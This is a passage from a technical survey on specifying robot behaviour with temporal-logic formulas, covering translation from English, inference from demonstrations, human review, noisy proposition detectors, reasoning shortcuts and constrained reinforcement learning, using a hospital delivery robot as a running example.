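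A formula that a program can read may still be wrong. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) reports that 93.7% of its translator's outputs were well formed but only 27.8% were equivalent to the reference formula. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) found no study with a semantic error rate below 10% for open-ended tasks. The mine rover results are better partly because the rover has a fixed map and a limited set of commands. The survey also warns that an unsafe plan can pass a check against a wrong formula.

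Reported accuracies are hard to compare because researchers score translations differently. *RESTL* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) trains an STL translator with four reward models and reports accuracies of 68.4% and 59.9% on two datasets. Its measure compares symbols with the reference, so it can penalise a correct formula written in another way. The paper also shows errors by an earlier model that would be wrong under any scoring method, such as translating "remains less than 0.3" with "eventually" instead of "always" and leaving out the condition that a car must be in reverse gear. For strategic logics, which describe what groups of agents can bring about, *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) uses a language model as judge because there was no shared model of the environment in which to test equivalence.

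Some failures come from how the English is worded rather than from the translator. Bayat and colleagues reviewed the sentences that every model had got wrong and rewrote 29.3% of the paraphrases in their benchmark, which raised average accuracy by 9 to 11 percentage points. Better models won't eliminate these failures when an instruction has several reasonable meanings.

### Translators that abstain

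A system that translates instructions into formulas can return uncertain translations to a person instead of using them. *SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) scores each formula in two ways. For the first score, one language model translates the formula back into English and another judges how well the result matches the original instruction. The second score is how often the translator reaches an equivalent formula when it repeats the task five times. The system uses the formula only if the combined score passes a threshold.

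Setting the threshold takes $n$ instructions with known correct formulas. If $L$ wrong translations among them would pass, the threshold is acceptable when

$$\frac{L+1}{n+1} \leq \alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the risk budget. With 600 examples and a budget of 10%, at most 59 wrong translations may pass. Among the acceptable thresholds, the system chooses the one that lets through the most formulas.

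The translator in the main test, GPT-5.2 with twenty examples in its prompt, got about half of its formulas wrong. With a 10% budget, the system accepted 34.7% of the STL translations and none of the LTL ones. It accepted 88.9% of the translations from a model fine-tuned for spatial tasks, which got about 15% of them wrong.

The error budget is a share of all instructions, including those the system returns instead of accepting. If the system accepts 34.7% of instructions and wrongly accepted ones make up 10% of all instructions, then 29% of the accepted formulas are wrong and the guarantee still holds. The guarantee assumes that new instructions resemble the examples used to set the threshold. Repeating a translation and getting equivalent formulas is, on its own, a weak test of whether it is correct. When the translator consistently gave equivalent formulas for an STL instruction, 37.5%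 of those formulas were wrong.

Abstention is therefore most useful for deciding which formulas need the closest review. For a hospital with a dozen rules, it makes more sense to review all of them.

### Inferring a formula from demonstrations

Demonstrations help when people can perform a task correctly but can't write down its rules. The designer supplies the propositions, their detectors and a set of candidate formulas, and an algorithm looks for the candidate that best explains the demonstrations.

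Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, favour formulas that demonstrators satisfy much more often than an agent acting at random. If a share $p$ of demonstrations satisfies a formula and random actions satisfy it with probability $q$, its score is

$$p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

provided that $p$ is at least $q$. Suppose that every demonstration delivers the medicine correctly, and that a robot moving at random reaches the ward in 20% of trials but collects the medicine first in only 2%. "Eventually ward" then scores 1.6, and the formula that also requires the medicine first scores 3.9. The algorithm correctly prefers the more specific one.

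An inferred formula can also be too specific. If every demonstrator happened to keep to the left of the corridor, and random movement produced both keeping left and a correct delivery in 1% of trials, the formula that includes keeping left would have the highest score, 4.6. Spurious cues are therefore a problem for inferred formulas as well as for reward models.

*Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2019) describes an algorithm that inferred a specification from 71 demonstrations in which six people set a dinner table without touching a centrepiece. The algorithm built formulas from clauses about what must always hold, what must eventually happen and what must come first. More than 90% of the inferred specification matched the true one. But in one version, the best formula after all 71 demonstrations also required the fork to go down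 before the spoon, which nobody had asked for. Only four demonstrations violated this clause, far too few to remove it, because the researchers had set the algorithm so that one violation cancelled about four conforming demonstrations.

An extra rule about forks is harmless, but an extra rule about corridors could exclude the route that patients and staff prefer. A person can at least find and delete such a rule, which is much harder to do with a spurious feature in a neural network.

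Inferred formulas can also cope better with changes in the environment. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues describe a simulated agent that had to reach a charging tile without touching lava. A reward learned from demonstrations produced the right behaviour until the researchers removed one charging tile, after which it favoured a path through the lava. A formula that forbids lava would still rule out that path.

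### Asking people about examples

Asking people to label well-chosen examples can take far less effort than collecting demonstrations. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, Roy and Huang (2026) first list every formula up to a given size and remove those that conflict with a few labelled examples. Their algorithm then takes two of the remaining formulas and finds a sequence of events that satisfies only one of them. A person labels the sequence acceptable or unacceptable, and each label eliminates at least one formula.

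Suppose the hospital robot enters the ward and then collects the medicine. This behavior satisfies "eventually medicine and eventually ward" but violates the formula with "until". A nurse who rejects the behavior corrects the translation error without reading any logic.

Roy and Huang tested the method on 36 formulas. When it compared all the remaining candidates, it found a formula equivalent to the target in every run. This took an average of 16.2 labels when any sequence was possible and 12.5 in simulated environments. Both averages include ten initial examples. The person can also give hints, such as "something required is missing". Correct hints reduced the number of labels by up to 16%, but when the algorithm used wrong hints to narrow its search, it succeeded in only 54–74% of runs.

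The "person" in these experiments was a program that never made a labelling mistake. The algorithm permanently discards every formula that conflicts with a label, so one mistake can eliminate the correct formula. If a nurse mislabelled one example in twenty, the chance of getting all 16 labels right would be 44%. The method also needs a limit on formula size, and raising that limit even slightly takes much more memory and time. Roy and Huang list a study with human users as future work.

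### Whether people can tell what a specification allows

In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested the kind of judgment a person has to make when approving a specification. They recruited 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Each participant reviewed 30 cases from a game of capture the flag on a grid. Each case consisted of a starting position and an STL specification for the blue team's movements. Participants had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win, whether some such plan could lose, or whether no plan could satisfy it.

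Participants received an explanation of the notation, practice questions with feedback, and money for correct answers. They still averaged 13.6 out of 30, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications in the pool guaranteed a win, so someone who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50%.

Participants were biased towards answering "valid". They were usually right about specifications that guaranteed a win and usually wrong about those that allowed a loss. This bias is worse for safety than the opposite one, because the reviewer approves a rule that permits the failure. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may find one winning plan and stop looking.

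Experience helped somewhat, but the participants who knew formal methods were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Each case showed the raw formula, an indented English version or a decision tree. People preferred the English, but the format made no detectable difference to their scores, so unfamiliar symbols can't be the whole explanation.

Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that described formal specifications as interpretable. None had tested that claim on anyone other than the paper's own authors.

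These results are strong evidence against relying on people to approve a specification just by reading it. They don't show that reward models are easier to understand, since neither user study included one. Formulas also have the advantage that software can determine exactly whether a route satisfies one, without anyone having to read it, and can often find a route that satisfies the formula but looks wrong. Formulas with learned weights keep some of this advantage, but readers also have to interpret the weights.

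Several aids remain untested. Siu and colleagues propose showing example plans next to a specification, asking people to choose between several specifications, and training them to look for failures. Greenman and colleagues think that some errors would disappear if people had to give one sequence that satisfies a formula and one that doesn't. Their participants also had no tools for checking a formula's meaning. Bayat and colleagues' system translates each formula back into English and asks the user to confirm it, but they didn't measure how many errors users catch. The result for indented English is a reason to doubt that confirmation is enough, although clearer prose might work better.

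The most promising approach is to have software search for problems and people judge single examples. A developer could translate an instruction into a formula several times, find routes that some of the formulas allow and others forbid, and show those routes to hospital staff. The staff then don't have to imagine every possible plan, which was the hard part of the capture-the-flag task. Comparing the formulas won't catch an error they all share, so staff should also see some unusual routes that every formula allows.

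### What a specification costs over its life

Writing the first version takes little time. The 57 students in Greenman and colleagues' second round took a median of 93 minutes to answer 19 questions, or about five minutes each. Since they got almost half of the writing questions wrong, checking will usually take longer than writing. Setting up a translator for a new robot takes further expert work. For the mine rover, Schön and colleagues had to define 36 propositions and eleven families of command patterns.

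Preference labels take more work at the start than rules do. At two minutes per prompt, ranking the responses to InstructGPT's 33,000 prompts would take 1,100 hours. Sixteen examples for one rule, at two minutes each, take about half an hour, so a hundred rules would take little more than 50 hours. This comparison unfairly favours rules because it leaves out the detectors and the expert's time, and because one set of preference labels covers many qualities at once. For a handful of clear requirements, writing rules is still likely to be much less work.

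Maintaining the rules can change this balance. When the hospital starts using the robot to carry linen, the rule requiring it to hold medicine before entering the ward blocks every linen delivery. Someone has to notice the problem, rewrite the rule, check it against the others and usually retrain the policy. With ten rules, there are 45 pairs that could conflict, and with twenty there are 190. Software can find direct contradictions, but it can't tell whether the rules' combined effect is what the hospital wants.

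A change in the building can also expose a previously harmless mistake. In one of Roy and Huang's environments, a simulated taxi could complete a delivery only after picking up its passenger, so "eventually deliver" and "pick up, then deliver" were equivalent there. If the ward door opened only for a robot carrying medicine, no example from that hospital could show whether the formula needed a clause about the medicine. Once the hospital replaced the door, the shorter formula would let the robot enter empty-handed.

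Reward models also need maintenance, because a new errand or building calls for new comparisons, and it is hard to know in advance how many will be enough. When the team revises a specification, it can at least see which clause it changed and rerun the specification on every route that staff have already judged. Keeping those routes, with a note of why staff accepted or rejected each one, takes little work and makes later revisions much safer.

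## Detecting whether a rule's conditions hold

A correct formula can still give the wrong verdict if its propositions are labelled incorrectly. The hospital robot can determine *ward* and *stairs* from its position on a map. For *medicine*, it may need a camera above the tray and a neural network to classify the images. This network can learn spurious cues, just as a reward model can. If most training images of a full tray came from the pharmacy, the network may respond to the pharmacy's shelves instead of the package. Poor visibility can also cause labelling errors. Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL*, give the example of a self-driving car that has to recognise a red light through a slush-covered lens.

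### How small errors add up

Suppose the tray is empty and the network wrongly detects medicine in 1% of steps, with each error independent of the others. The automaton moves from *no medicine* to *carrying* at the first detection and has no transition back. The chance that it has gone wrong by step $N$ is

$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^N$$

The probability of at least one false detection is 10% after 10 steps, 63% after 100 and 87% after 200, which is just over three minutes at one step per second. After that error, the automaton allows the robot to enter the ward empty-handed and counts the visit as a delivery. The stricter formula requires *ward* and *medicine* at the same moment, so an empty-handed visit counts only if a second false detection occurs inside the ward. One probably will if the robot waits there for a few minutes.

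Missed detections do less harm here. If the network fails to detect the medicine in 1% of the steps when the robot is carrying it, the automaton usually changes state on time and occasionally a step late.

If errors are independent, requiring three detections in a row before the automaton changes state reduces the chance of a false change within 200 steps to about 0.02%. A real pickup then registers two steps later than before.

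Real errors tend to cluster because the same smudge or reflection causes repeated mistakes. Suppose a smudged lens affects 1% of deliveries and the network is wrong at every step of those deliveries. The error rate per step is still 1%, but the automaton now goes wrong in 1% of deliveries instead of the 87% expected with independent errors. Requiring three detections in a row no longer helps, since the smudge produces 200 in a row. If the cause is a place, such as a window where sunlight glints off the empty tray, training can teach the robot to drive past it. The error rate per step is therefore a poor guide to how often the rule will fail, and a hospital should count failures over whole deliveries.

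### Tracking a probability instead of a state

A system can keep a probability for each automaton state, called a belief, and give the policy this belief instead of a single state. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares the simple method of treating each label as certain with two ways of computing a belief.

The first, independent belief updating, starts from the previous belief $b_{t-1}$ and the detector's probability $P_t(\sigma)$ for each possible set of labels $\sigma$. It adds up every way of arriving in state $u$:

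$$b_t(u) = \sum_{u'} \sum_{\sigma} b_{t-1}(u')\, P_t(\sigma)\, \mathbf{1}\big[\delta(u',\sigma) = u\big]$$

Here $\delta$ is the automaton's transition rule, and the last factor is 1 if $\sigma$ takes the automaton from $u'$ to $u$ and 0 otherwise. The formula treats each observation as independent evidence. In one of the paper's examples, a mining robot digs repeatedly in a cell that its detector gives a 30% chance of holding gold. The belief that the robot has gold is 0.3 after one dig, 0.51 after two, and $1 - 0.7^k$ after $k$. The true probability stays at 0.3, because either every dig in that cell yields gold or none does. Likewise, if a detector gives the hospital robot's empty tray a 1% chance of holding medicine at every step, the belief reaches 87% by step 200.

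The second method, temporal dependency modelling, trains a network to predict the automaton's state from the whole history. The network can learn that looking at the same cell again gives no new information.

The experiments used the mining grid, two larger grid worlds and a simulated robot car. For all but the mining grid, the researchers trained the detectors on 2,000 episodes of random behaviour labelled with the true propositions and automaton states. Policies received the true rewards in training but had to act without true labels afterwards.

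| Environment | Labels treated as certain | Independent updating | Temporal dependency modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining: dig up gold, take it to a depot | Digs up worthless pyrite and leaves | Digs in the same cell repeatedly | Digs in several cells |
| Traffic light: fetch a package without running a red light | Reverses through the junction, even on red | Waits for green | Waits for green |
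| Kitchen: finish the chores, then leave | Does the chores | Stays outside the kitchen | Does the chores |
| Robot car: touch the pillar of the named colour | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

The most worrying result is that the agent reverses through the junction. Its camera faces forwards, so it can't see the light when it reverses. The light is red less than half the time, so the most likely label is "no violation", and the method records that label as fact. The agent receives the penalty only when it gets home. In the kitchen, each chore has a one-in-three chance of already being done. An agent that waits outside for ten steps becomes 98% confident that any given chore is done, although it has no new information.

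Temporal dependency modelling performed nearly as well as an agent with perfect labels in all four environments. A recurrent policy, which has memory but no automaton, made little progress in any of them. The robot car succeeded with every method, partly because it could drive closer to a pillar whenever the detector's output was uncertain.

The best method is also the least reusable, because its network predicts the states of one automaton. When the hospital revises a rule, someone has to retrain the network. Li and colleagues also warn that some transitions may be too rare to learn. If a robot almost never enters the stairwell, its data will contain almost no examples of the most important state.

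Beliefs can help even when nobody has written the automaton. In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) infer the automaton from noisy labels and use the belief to decide when to infer it again. Their method performed about as well as methods given a handwritten automaton, and better than a recurrent policy.

### Learning each proposition from labelled examples

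Most of these methods need a detector to start with. The direct way to get one is to label recorded behaviour with the propositions and train a classifier on the labels. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) does this once and then uses the classifier to compute rewards for any automaton built from the same propositions. It also learns from the same recordings how close the agent is to making each proposition true, and rewards progress towards the next transition.

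The main comparison was with a second network that learned the reward for each whole task directly from the same recordings, without using propositions. In a simulated robot workspace with two drawers and three boxes, the method that learned propositions solved the task of picking up all three boxes in order, although no recording showed the robot handling more than one. On lifting and holding the red box, it averaged a return of 1,538, compared with 736 for the best recording. The policies trained on the whole-task reward scored zero on every robot task, even though they scored highly on the learned reward itself.

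On a grid of coloured shapes, the proposition-based method scored between 0.94 and 1.00 on the three tasks whose maximum score was 1. The whole-task reward led to scores of zero or below. This is good evidence that learning small parts and combining them by logic generalises better than learning the whole, at least when the recordings contain few successes. But the labels came from a program with access to the simulator, so they were free of human error. The method also depended on the progress rewards, scoring zero on every robot task without them.

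### Using a vision-language model as the detector

A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, can label whether propositions hold without training on the new environment. *RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) uses one to mark the steps of recorded episodes at which each proposition holds. It then weights each label by how often the model is right about that proposition, using true- and false-positive rates estimated from a small set of hand-labelled episodes.

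For the hospital robot, suppose the model detects medicine in 95% of steps when it is there and 1% when it isn't. In the corridor, the chance that someone puts medicine on the tray is one in 10,000 per step. After one detection, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{0.0001 \times 0.95}{0.0001 \times 0.95 + 0.9999 \times 0.01} \approx 0.009$$

A single detection therefore raises the belief to about 1%, whereas a system that treated the label as certain would raise it to 100%. A second consecutive detection raises it to 48% and a third to 99%. These updates are sensible if errors are independent, but a smudged lens can still mislead the system within three steps.

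Knowledge of the environment gives more protection against false detections. If the system is built to assume that pickups happen only at the pharmacy, no number of detections in the corridor will change its estimate of whether a pickup has happened. But it will also miss a real pickup when a nurse hands over medicine in the corridor.

Parac, Ardon and colleagues tested the method with the open model Gemma 4 31B on a grid world, a simulated robot arm and a 3D collection game. They compared it with three alternatives that don't use an automaton: imitating the recordings, asking the vision-language model to estimate progress, and asking it whether the whole task was complete. The labels were hardest to get right for the robot arm, where success rates were as follows.

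| Task | Best method without an automaton | Labels treated as certain | Independent updating | Belief using error rates and prior knowledge | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer and window | 73% | 59% | 49% | 98% | 98% |
| Close both, then lock them | 10% | 16% | 13% | 53% | 97% |
| Put cube in drawer | 6% | 84% | 84% | 87% | 86% |
| Put cube in drawer, open window | 2% | 53% | 44% | 73% | 72% |

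The belief recovered nearly all the performance lost to label errors on the first and last tasks. It recovered less than half on the second, the only task that requires recognising a closed drawer and window, which the model did least reliably. On the grid and in the game, the labels were accurate enough that the tracking method made little difference. When the researchers flipped 2% of the grid labels at random, success on a task with ordering rules fell to 79% with the belief and 55% without it.

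The system can also write its own propositions and automata from a plain-language description. The automata were correct in 114 of 120 attempts, and the other six were malformed. The success rates above come from versions written by experts, so they measure only the detector and the tracking.

### Training the detector through the automaton

Sometimes the designer knows the automaton but has no labels for its propositions. Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2024), in *Neural Reward Machines*, train the detector from rewards instead. They turn the automaton into a fixed layer of a neural network:

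$$b_t = \sum_j p_j\, b_{t-1} T_j$$

The detector gives each symbol $j$ a probability $p_j$, and $T_j$ is a table with a 1 for each transition that the symbol causes and a 0 elsewhere. The network predicts the reward from the belief $b_t$. If the prediction differs from the reward the agent received, gradient descent passes the error back through the layer and adjusts the detector. The policy trains at the same time on the observation and the current belief. The formula is the same independent update as before, so it can also overcount repeated evidence.

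*DeepDFA* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2026) tested a jointly trained system on a grid with a pickaxe, a gem, a door and lava, where the agent saw either its coordinates or an image. It compared the system with a recurrent network given only the rewards and an ordinary reward machine given perfect labels. When the reward rose with each stage of the task, the jointly trained system ended close to the reward machine, and the recurrent network did worse.

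Results were much worse when rewards came only at success or failure. On tasks without forbidden items, the jointly trained system was only slightly better than the recurrent network. On tasks with forbidden items, it learned to avoid them but didn't complete the rest of the task. Results with perfect labels were similar, so poor exploration was also a cause. Forbidden items are easier to identify because each brings an immediate penalty, whereas a reward for visiting three items shows only that the last observation was one of the three.

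Rewarding the robot at each stage requires someone to know when it picked up the medicine, which is nearly the same information as the missing label. This requirement limits the method's use in a hospital. A nurse's confirmation at the end of the delivery is harder to detect than the pickup.

The same layer can classify recorded sequences. On surveillance videos of two people meeting or walking together, *DeepDFA* reached 0.85 on F1, a score that balances false and missed detections, compared with 0.78 for a transformer and 0.56 for another recurrent network. The lead over the transformer is weak evidence that *DeepDFA* is better, because there were only three test sequences and each model's learning rate was chosen from three options by its score on those same sequences.

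Dewidar and Umili (2025), in *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, learn the automaton as well, and their method generally did better than recurrent networks on the same kind of grid. They had to specify the number of symbols. The learned symbols have no names, so anyone reading the automaton has to work out what each one means.

### Right answers from the wrong symbols

A jointly trained detector can fully satisfy the logic while giving the symbols the wrong meanings. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) reviews this problem, known as a reasoning shortcut. Its main example is a car that learns from correct driving decisions and the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light". Both conditions require the car to stop, and nothing else in the training distinguishes them, so the detector may label both as "red light". The mistake becomes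 visible when a new rule lets the car proceed in an emergency if there is no pedestrian.

| Scene | Detector's label | Decision under the first rule | Decision in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road | Neither | Go (correct) | Go (correct) |
| Red light | Red light | Stop (correct) | Go (correct) |
| Pedestrian | Red light | Stop (correct) | Go (wrong) |
| Both | Red light | Stop (correct) | Go (wrong) |

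Accuracy under the first rule is 100%, so testing decisions alone cannot find the fault. The system also loses the interpretability that made symbols attractive, because it explains that it stopped for a red light when in fact a child was crossing. A formal proof that the car always stops when *pedestrian* is true does not guarantee that it stops for real pedestrians if the detector never applies that label.

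*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes a simpler shortcut, in which a detector satisfies "if P then Q" by always classifying P as false. Given the rule "if a patient is near, the robot is moving slowly", the detector could learn never to detect a patient. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) describes another, in which a network trained on pairs of handwritten digits labeled only with their sum can classify every pair that adds up to 10 as 8 and 2. Ordinary gradient training doesn't push the network away from such a solution, because the loss is already at its minimum.

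More data of the same kind will not always help. Umili and colleagues counted the ways to reassign the meanings of five symbols without changing the automaton's output on any sequence. Of 3,125 assignments, an average of 27.3 left the output unchanged for tasks without forbidden items, and 6 did for tasks with them. Both counts include the correct assignment. For example, if a task is to visit the pickaxe, the door and the lava in any order, no set of rewards can show which is which.

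The most reliable countermeasure is to label the symbols directly in at least some examples. Prototype methods, such as the one in *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025), try to reduce the number of labels needed by comparing new inputs with typical examples of each concept.

Another approach is to add rules or tasks that separate the symbols. Training the car on the emergency rule as well would penalise a detector that merged pedestrians with red lights. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) gives an algorithm that finds the alternative meanings a rule set allows and adds constraints until only the intended meaning remains. It also proves that checking whether a rule set is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Any added rule has to be true of the world, and there may be no natural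 rule that separates two concepts with identical roles.

Developers can also change the training objective, for example by requiring the symbols to contain enough information to reconstruct the input. This discourages merging two concepts into one but doesn't prevent swapping their names. Another option is to train several detectors that fit the rules equally well. If they disagree about a symbol, the rules don't determine its meaning, and a person should label some of those cases. Training several detectors doesn't remove the shortcut, however. Marconato and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet found an effective remedy that avoids substantial labelling.

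For the hospital robot, direct labelling is the better choice. Its rules use three propositions, two of which can be determined from a map, and staff could label several hundred tray images for the third in an afternoon. They should include empty trays at the pharmacy and full ones elsewhere, so that the background doesn't predict the label. A weight sensor in the tray would provide a second check whose errors are largely unrelated to smudges or sunlight.

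## Temporal-logic constraints on a learned reward

Once the robot's labels are reliable enough, a designer can require its policy to satisfy the formula and let the learned reward settle everything else. The policy $\pi$ then has to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] \quad \text{subject to} \quad P_\pi(\varphi) \geq p$$

where $r$ is the learned score of a run, $\varphi$ is the formula and $p$ is the required probability, such as 95%. Designers usually set $p$ below 100%, because a demand for certainty might leave no acceptable policy.

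### From the formula to a training signal

As before, software translates the formula into an automaton, and the policy chooses actions based on both the world state and the automaton state. The limits described earlier on learning to satisfy formulas without a deadline still apply.

For the delivery task, satisfying the formula now means reaching a pair that contains *delivered*, so the probability of satisfying it is a sum over such pairs. The expected reward is also a sum over pairs, with each pair's reward multiplied by how often the policy visits it. If the designer knows exactly how the environment behaves and the robot can see the environment's full state, a standard linear program can find the best policy.

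A discounted count can understate the probability of satisfying the formula. With a discount of 0.99 per step, a delivery that is certain to happen at step 100 adds only 0.37 to the count, which would look like a 37% chance of success. *Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales* (Djeumou, Ellis and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses a discounted count for the reward and an undiscounted one for the formula.

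When the environment is unknown, the robot learns by trial and error, and the constraint becomes a price on violations:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \lambda\,\big(1 - P_\pi(\varphi)\big)$$

The designer can fix the price $\lambda$ or let training adjust it. An adjustable price, called a multiplier, rises after each round in which the share of violating runs $v$ exceeds the allowance, and falls otherwise. For a 95% requirement and step size $\eta$, the update is

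$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(v - 0.05)\big)$$

On the robot's four routes, the best choice is A (score 9) when $\lambda$ is below 4 and C (score 5) when it is above 4. The solution to the constrained problem instead mixes the two, taking A in one run out of twenty and C in the rest. This policy still satisfies the formula 95% of the time, and its average score is 0.05 × 9 + 0.95 × 5 = 5.2, compared with 5 for always taking C. In a hospital with 200 deliveries a day, the robot would deliberately go through the stairwell ten times, although the designer meant the 5% to allow for accidents. One remedy is to forbid the robot from steering into the stairwell and apply the 5% only to cases where a crowd pushes it in.

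The multiplier doesn't find this mixture either, at least if the policy fully adapts to each new value of $\lambda$. With $\eta = 1$ and $\lambda$ starting at zero, the robot takes A for five rounds, which raises $\lambda$ to 4.75. It then switches to C, and $\lambda$ falls by 0.05 a round until A is optimal again. Training then repeats a cycle of one round of A followed by nineteen of C. Compliance averages exactly 95% over each cycle, but in any given round the policy either always obeys the rule or never does. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) similarly object in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that the guarantees from multipliers hold only on average, and that nobody can average the parameters of a large model over its training.

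A fixed penalty above 4 makes the robot take C every time, as the hospital wanted. Whichever method the designer uses, tests should use the policy that will go into service. If 59 randomly chosen deliveries contain no violation, the hospital can be 95% confident that the true violation rate is below 5%.

### How large the penalty must be

The threshold of 4 assumes that the system catches every violation. Suppose it catches a share $q$ of them and wrongly reports a violation in a share $f$ of proper deliveries. Route A is then worth $9 - q\lambda$ and route C is worth $5 - f\lambda$, so C wins only if

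$$\lambda > \frac{4}{q - f}$$

If the system catches half of the violations and raises no false alarms, the penalty has to exceed 8. If it also raises false alarms in 10% of proper deliveries, the penalty has to exceed 10.

The usual penalty for drifting from the starting policy raises the threshold too. If that policy picks each route equally often and $\beta = 1$, a violation penalty of 5 still leaves 23% of deliveries breaking the formula, and reducing that to 5% requires a violation penalty of about 6.8. But the drift penalty also makes the policy change gradually with the violation penalty, so a multiplier can settle at one value.

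Shah, Voloshin and colleagues (2024), in *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay*, prove a general bound for a stricter goal, which is to satisfy the formula as often as possible and then maximise reward. Their training signal for the formula is a discounted count of visits to the automaton's accepting states, which a run must keep revisiting to satisfy the formula. A fixed weight $\lambda$ on this count is large enough if

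$$\lambda > \frac{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}{\epsilon\,(1-\gamma)}$$

Here $R_{\max}$ and $R_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest rewards per step, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Dividing their difference by $1-\gamma$ gives the largest possible difference in total discounted reward between two policies. The gap $\epsilon$ is how far the best non-compliant policy falls short on the formula's count. With rewards between 0 and 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and a gap of 0.1, the weight must exceed 1,000.

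To use this bound with a learned reward, a designer should first clip the scores to a fixed range. The gap is harder to find. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that it is often unknown and treat the weight as a setting to tune. They tuned it in a simulated world where an agent had to keep visiting three coloured regions and avoid a fourth, while small bonus regions gave ordinary reward.

| Weight on the formula | Average tours completed | Bonus reward |
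|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0 | 62.7 |
| 200 | 0.0 | 69.6 |
| 300 | 2.0 | 37.2 |
| 400 | 2.1 | 34.3 |

The change between 200 and 300 is abrupt, as it is for the robot at 4. Someone who tried only the first two weights could easily conclude that the weight had no effect.

A large weight also has no effect if the agent never succeeds. When the formula gave reward only for a completed tour, the agent found the bonuses first and never completed one. Even with the bonuses removed from training, it averaged only 0.8 tours. The method in the table lists every route through the automaton to an accepting state. After each episode, it picks the route on which the agent got furthest and gives an equal share of the reward for each step along it. The delivery robot would get half the reward for collecting the medicine and half for reaching the ward.

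In two simulated robot environments, agents trained on rewards based on satisfaction margins learned to increase those rewards but completed no tours.

### Inferring a reward from demonstrations under a formula

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from demonstrations instead of comparisons. Many rewards can explain the same demonstrations, especially when the demonstrator knew more than the robot can see. For example, a nurse who knows that a corridor is blocked will turn off early, and a robot that can't see the blockage may infer that the nurse prefers side corridors. Djeumou and colleagues use a temporal formula to supply some of this missing knowledge.

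The algorithm alternates between two steps. First it holds the reward fixed and looks for a policy that earns high reward, satisfies the formula with the required probability and otherwise stays as random as possible. Then it compares this policy with the demonstrations. If the demonstrators spent more time on roads than the policy does, the algorithm raises the reward for roads.

Finding the policy is difficult when the robot observes only part of its surroundings, so the algorithm solves a series of linear approximations. After each one, it recomputes the probability that the new policy actually satisfies the formula, and it rejects policies that do worse overall. It guarantees only a local optimum. To ensure that every approximation has a solution, it lets policies fall below the required probability, so in practice the constraint is a large penalty for the shortfall.

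| Task | Formula and required probability | What the formula changed |
|---|---|---|
| Leave a maze, seeing only the nearest walls | Never enter a trap (90%) | Copying an expert who saw the whole maze no longer reduced performance much |
| Reach an exit past two patrols | Stay undetected until the exit (98%) | The agent learned an optimal policy instead of failing the task |
| Drive through a simulated village | Stay off gravel until the destination (90%) | The vehicle avoided gravel, which the demonstrator had often crossed |
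| Catch a player before it escapes | Eventually catch the player (98%) | Nothing |

In the maze, when the expert could see everything, leaving out the formula made policies without memory perform 57% worse and policies with memory 18% worse.

The formula added nothing to the catching task, partly because the reward already had terms for catching the player and for letting it escape. The maze reward also had a term for traps, though, so this doesn't fully explain the result. Unlike the maze, the catching task had a simple optimal policy that needed no memory, so the agent's limited view did little harm. A formula is therefore most useful when the demonstrations are misleading or leave something out.

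The paper explains the village experiment's formula "not gravel until destination" as a rule that doesn't require the vehicle to arrive. In standard LTL, the formula does require arrival. Greenman and colleagues found the same misreading of "until" among students.

The temporal-logic formula alone was not enough to make the maze agent perform well. Given only "never enter a trap", the agent mostly stood still. Given only "eventually reach the exit", it was slow and scored 28.63, compared with a best possible 47.83. Adding a small penalty for each step raised both versions' scores to 47.83.

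The method needs a complete model of how the environment and sensors behave, which a hospital rarely has. In the maze, the formula cut the number of iterations to an eighth, but learning was only about three times faster because the formula nearly doubled the number of variables. Finding one policy for a known reward took 58 minutes in a version of the patrol task with about 20,000 states.

### Using formulas to rank demonstrations

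A formula can also be used to judge which demonstrations are worth copying. In *Learning from Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic*, Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis (2021) score each demonstration by a weighted sum of its satisfaction margins on every formula, with more weight on hard requirements such as avoiding obstacles. They assign reward along the path of a good demonstration, increasing it towards the goal. In a bad demonstration, they penalize only the states where a rule was broken, so even failed demonstrations are useful.

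This method needed three to five demonstrations in small grid worlds, where a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning needed 70 to 800. In a simple car-control task, it needed two or three instead of 10 to 20. However, the standard method received no formulas. In the grids, the formulas specified that the learner should avoid obstacles and reach the goal quickly, which is most of the task, so much of the reduction in demonstrations comes from the knowledge that a person wrote into the formulas.

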